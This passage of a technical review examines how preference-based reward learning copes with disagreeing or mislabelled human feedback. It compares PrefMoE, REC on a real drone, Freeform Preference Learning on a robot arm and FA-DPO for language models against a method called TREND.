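When labels come from a crowd, some of the apparent errors are differences of opinion. One person may prefer the faster walker and another the steadier one. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, argue that a single reward model averages these criteria into one that fits nobody well. Their reward model contains four smaller networks, called experts (these are parts of the program, not people), and scores a segment as follows:

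1. A shared network summarises how the states and actions change over the segment.
2. A router turns that summary into four weights that add up to 1.
3. Each expert gives every step a score, and the reward is the weighted average of the four.

PrefMoE trains its router and experts together on the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with a small penalty if the router relies too heavily on one expert. The router receives the segment but not the identity of the person who labelled it, so PrefMoE can apply different criteria to different kinds of behaviour but can't learn that two annotators want different things. If they disagree about the same pair, it still has to give one answer. TriTrust-PBRL at least records who gave each label.

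Yuan and colleagues used labels from 100 crowd workers for walking and maze tasks, and from ten annotators for Meta-World. They then trained policies offline on recorded behaviour, with five runs per task. The baselines were a standard reward model, the same kind of model with a version of RIME's filter, and PrefMMT, which is PrefMoE with only one expert. The table gives average scores, which for Meta-World are percentage success rates.

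| Tasks | Standard model | With RIME's filter | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six locomotion tasks | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Two mazes | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Five Meta-World tasks | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

(The published locomotion average for PrefMoE is 84.3, but its six scores average 83.5.)

Much of the improvement over the standard model came from PrefMMT, which processes the whole segment instead of one step at a time. PrefMoE's extra experts added about 6 points on locomotion and the mazes but only about 1 on Meta-World, where they helped on three tasks and hurt on two. Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of annotators while keeping the number of pairs fixed. On locomotion, the gap between PrefMoE and PrefMMT nearly disappeared with ten annotators and grew as the number rose to 100, which supports their explanation that the experts help with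 diverse opinions.

RIME's filter improved the standard model on locomotion but not on Meta-World, where it lowered success on three of the five tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the Meta-World labels were mostly consistent, so the filter removed labels for close comparisons instead of mistaken labels, but they give no disagreement rate that would confirm this. Still, the results show that a filter designed for random flips doesn't always help with human labels.

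Yuan and colleagues also flipped a further 10%, 20% or 30% of the locomotion labels at random. For every extra 10% flipped, PrefMMT lost about 6.8 points, PrefMoE 3.4 and the filtered model 2.5. With an extra 30% flipped, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score and the filtered model about 89%, so PrefMoE's experts gave no more proportional protection than the filter did. PrefMoE still scored higher because it started higher. The locomotion tasks come from D4RL, where scores are only a rough guide to the quality of the learned rewards.

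PrefMoE doesn't use expert demonstrations to correct the labels, so it can't show whether demonstrations would help when people's opinions conflict. In TREND, a demonstration would pull the policy towards the demonstrator's taste. TREND's filter might add to this effect by discarding a minority's answers, because those answers would have high losses even if everyone had answered correctly.

### A drone trained on one person's preferences

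Merk and colleagues took preference learning to a real aircraft, a 220-gram drone with four rotors. Their method, REC, trains five reward networks and uses the spread between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. If μ is the average predicted total for a clip and σ its uncertainty, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first clip is

$$P = \Phi_N\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

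Φ_N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the first clip leads by 1 and both uncertainties are 0.5, the probability is 92%. If both are 2, it falls to 64%. REC also gives the policy a bonus for visiting states where the networks' predictions differ, and before each update it restarts the network that predicts the newest labels worst.

This uncertainty doesn't measure how reliable the annotator is. If an annotator consistently favours the wrong kind of clip, all five networks can learn the same mistake and agree on it. REC is better suited to uncertainty from having few labels.

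In simulation, with 1,000 scripted labels and no added errors, REC reached an average score of 382 on continuous loops. A standard preference method reached 239, and training directly on the hand-written reward reached 432. Each average comes from only three runs, with standard deviations of 81, 158 and 191 respectively, so the ranking is uncertain.

The human version also used 1,000 labels. The annotator answered "I can't tell" for 64 further pairs, which the program replaced. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The policy then flew the loops on the real drone without further training. A second policy learned a vertical figure-of-eight from human preferences alone.

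The flights show that a policy trained on one person's preferences can work outside the simulator. They are weaker evidence for REC itself, because all four policies that Merk and colleagues flew could perform the loops, including the one trained with the standard method. The drone learned without demonstrations, and nobody added wrong labels.

### Freeform Preference Learning on a robot arm

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used both demonstrations and preferences on a real Franka arm. In one task, a robot has to move toast onto a plate. If one robot uses the spatula but drops the toast, and another delivers it with its fingers, it isn't clear which did better overall. Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) addresses this source of unreliable labels by letting annotators compare the two on separate criteria, such as hygiene and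 speed, which they can name in their own words.

A single reward model learns to score a recording on any named criterion. The policy then learns to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, with their scores included in its instructions. At test time, the operator asks for high scores. Demonstrations have a larger role than in TREND because the policy learns only by imitation. The preferences determine which of the imitated behaviours it produces.

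The table shows success rates in per cent, with 20 trials for each method on each task. "Imitation only" uses no preferences, and "overall preference" uses one question about each pair.

| Task | Demonstrations | Pairs compared | Imitation only | Overall preference | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 100 | 325 | 68 | 64 | 94 |
| Plating toast | 148 | 295 | 15 | 0 | 70 |
| Folding shorts | 138 | 239 | 10 | 25 | 55 |
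| Putting a cube in the chosen bowl | 0 | 250 | 33 | 43 | 81 |

(The paper also says that every task started from demonstrations, so the zero for the cube task is hard to interpret.)

Adding overall preferences to imitation raised the average success rate only from 31% to 33%, and collecting several times as many labels raised it only to 34%. FPL averaged 75%. More answers to an ambiguous question were evidently much less useful than answers to clearer ones. Annotators could also answer several of the clearer questions after watching a pair once, and each label took a little over half as long as an overall preference.

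Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, found a related problem in simulation that affects even perfect labels. If an annotator wants the larger box and the larger box is always red, the reward model may learn to favour red and then pick the wrong box when the colours change. Asking annotators for a short reason made the learned rewards up to 1.5 times as accurate in such tests. A demonstration with the same red box wouldn't have shown whether size or colour mattered.

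Torne and colleagues didn't add wrong labels or vary the number of demonstrations, so their hardware experiments with FPL use both kinds of feedback but don't test whether one protects against errors in the other, which is the question TREND addresses in simulation. The same is true of Palan and colleagues' experiment with a real Fetch arm.

Training with TREND on a real arm would be slow. Its easier tasks took a million training steps, or about 28 hours of continuous movement for an arm that takes ten steps per second. Merk and colleagues avoided this by training in simulation, while Torne and colleagues started from a pretrained model and learned from stored recordings. A practical hardware version of TREND would probably need one of these shortcuts, and either could change how much the demonstrations help.

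### Language models

Language models usually learn first by imitating written examples, which serve as demonstrations, and then from people's choices between pairs of responses. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how labelling errors that depend on content affect the second stage.

They based their method, FA-DPO, on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response as highly rewarded if the model has become more likely to give it than the imitation-trained model was. FA-DPO adds the formula for random flips given earlier, but with a different flip probability ε for each pair, which a small model estimates from features such as response length.

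FA-DPO reduces the effect of suspicious labels. If the language model assigns a label only a 5% chance of being right, DPO gives that label a weight of 0.95 in its update. FA-DPO lowers the weight to about 0.06 if it estimates a 30% chance that the label was flipped. If that estimate is above 50%, FA-DPO treats the label as reversed.

Xu and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, using a rule based on the content of each pair. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small language model. Accuracy is how often the model's implied reward ranks two responses correctly. The win rate is how often its responses are preferred to those of the imitation-trained model, so 50% means learning from preferences brought no benefit.

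| Dataset and method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 69.8% |
| HH_Golden, DPO | 98.9% | 58.6% | 87.0% | 26.9% |
| HH_Golden, FA-DPO | 99.6% | 98.8% | 88.7% | 78.6% |

On UltraFeedback, DPO's implied reward became little better than chance, yet its responses stayed almost as good as before. In language models, as in robots, a policy can perform well even when its reward is inaccurate. On HH_Golden the responses got worse too. With only 10% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell to 34%, even though it started from demonstrations. The model would have scored 50% without any preference training.

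FA-DPO succeeded partly because the test was favourable. The rule flipped every label in the pairs it selected, so FA-DPO only had to identify those pairs and reverse their labels. The features also stay the same when the two responses swap places, so FA-DPO can learn that people make more mistakes on long responses, but not that they tend to favour the longer one.

The experiment doesn't test whether a continued imitation loss, like TREND's, would have helped, because imitation ended before preference training began. DPO measures its rewards against the imitation-trained model, which might offer some protection. SimPO doesn't use that reference, so it provides a rough comparison. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO had a higher win rate than SimPO on Llama-3.1-8B (56% to 39%) but a lower one on Mistral-7B (35% to 45%). The two methods differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence about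 whether the reference helps.

TREND's numbers don't carry over to language models. Xu and colleagues trained on more than 40,000 preference pairs from a fixed dataset, so the demonstrations couldn't help by leading the model to more informative pairs. Their model had also already learned from a large amount of text, whereas TREND's policy started from one to three demonstrations. Finally, a robot must deal with the physical results of its earlier mistakes, and a demonstration that keeps the gripper near the drawer handle prevents errors that have no close equivalent in choosing between two written answers.
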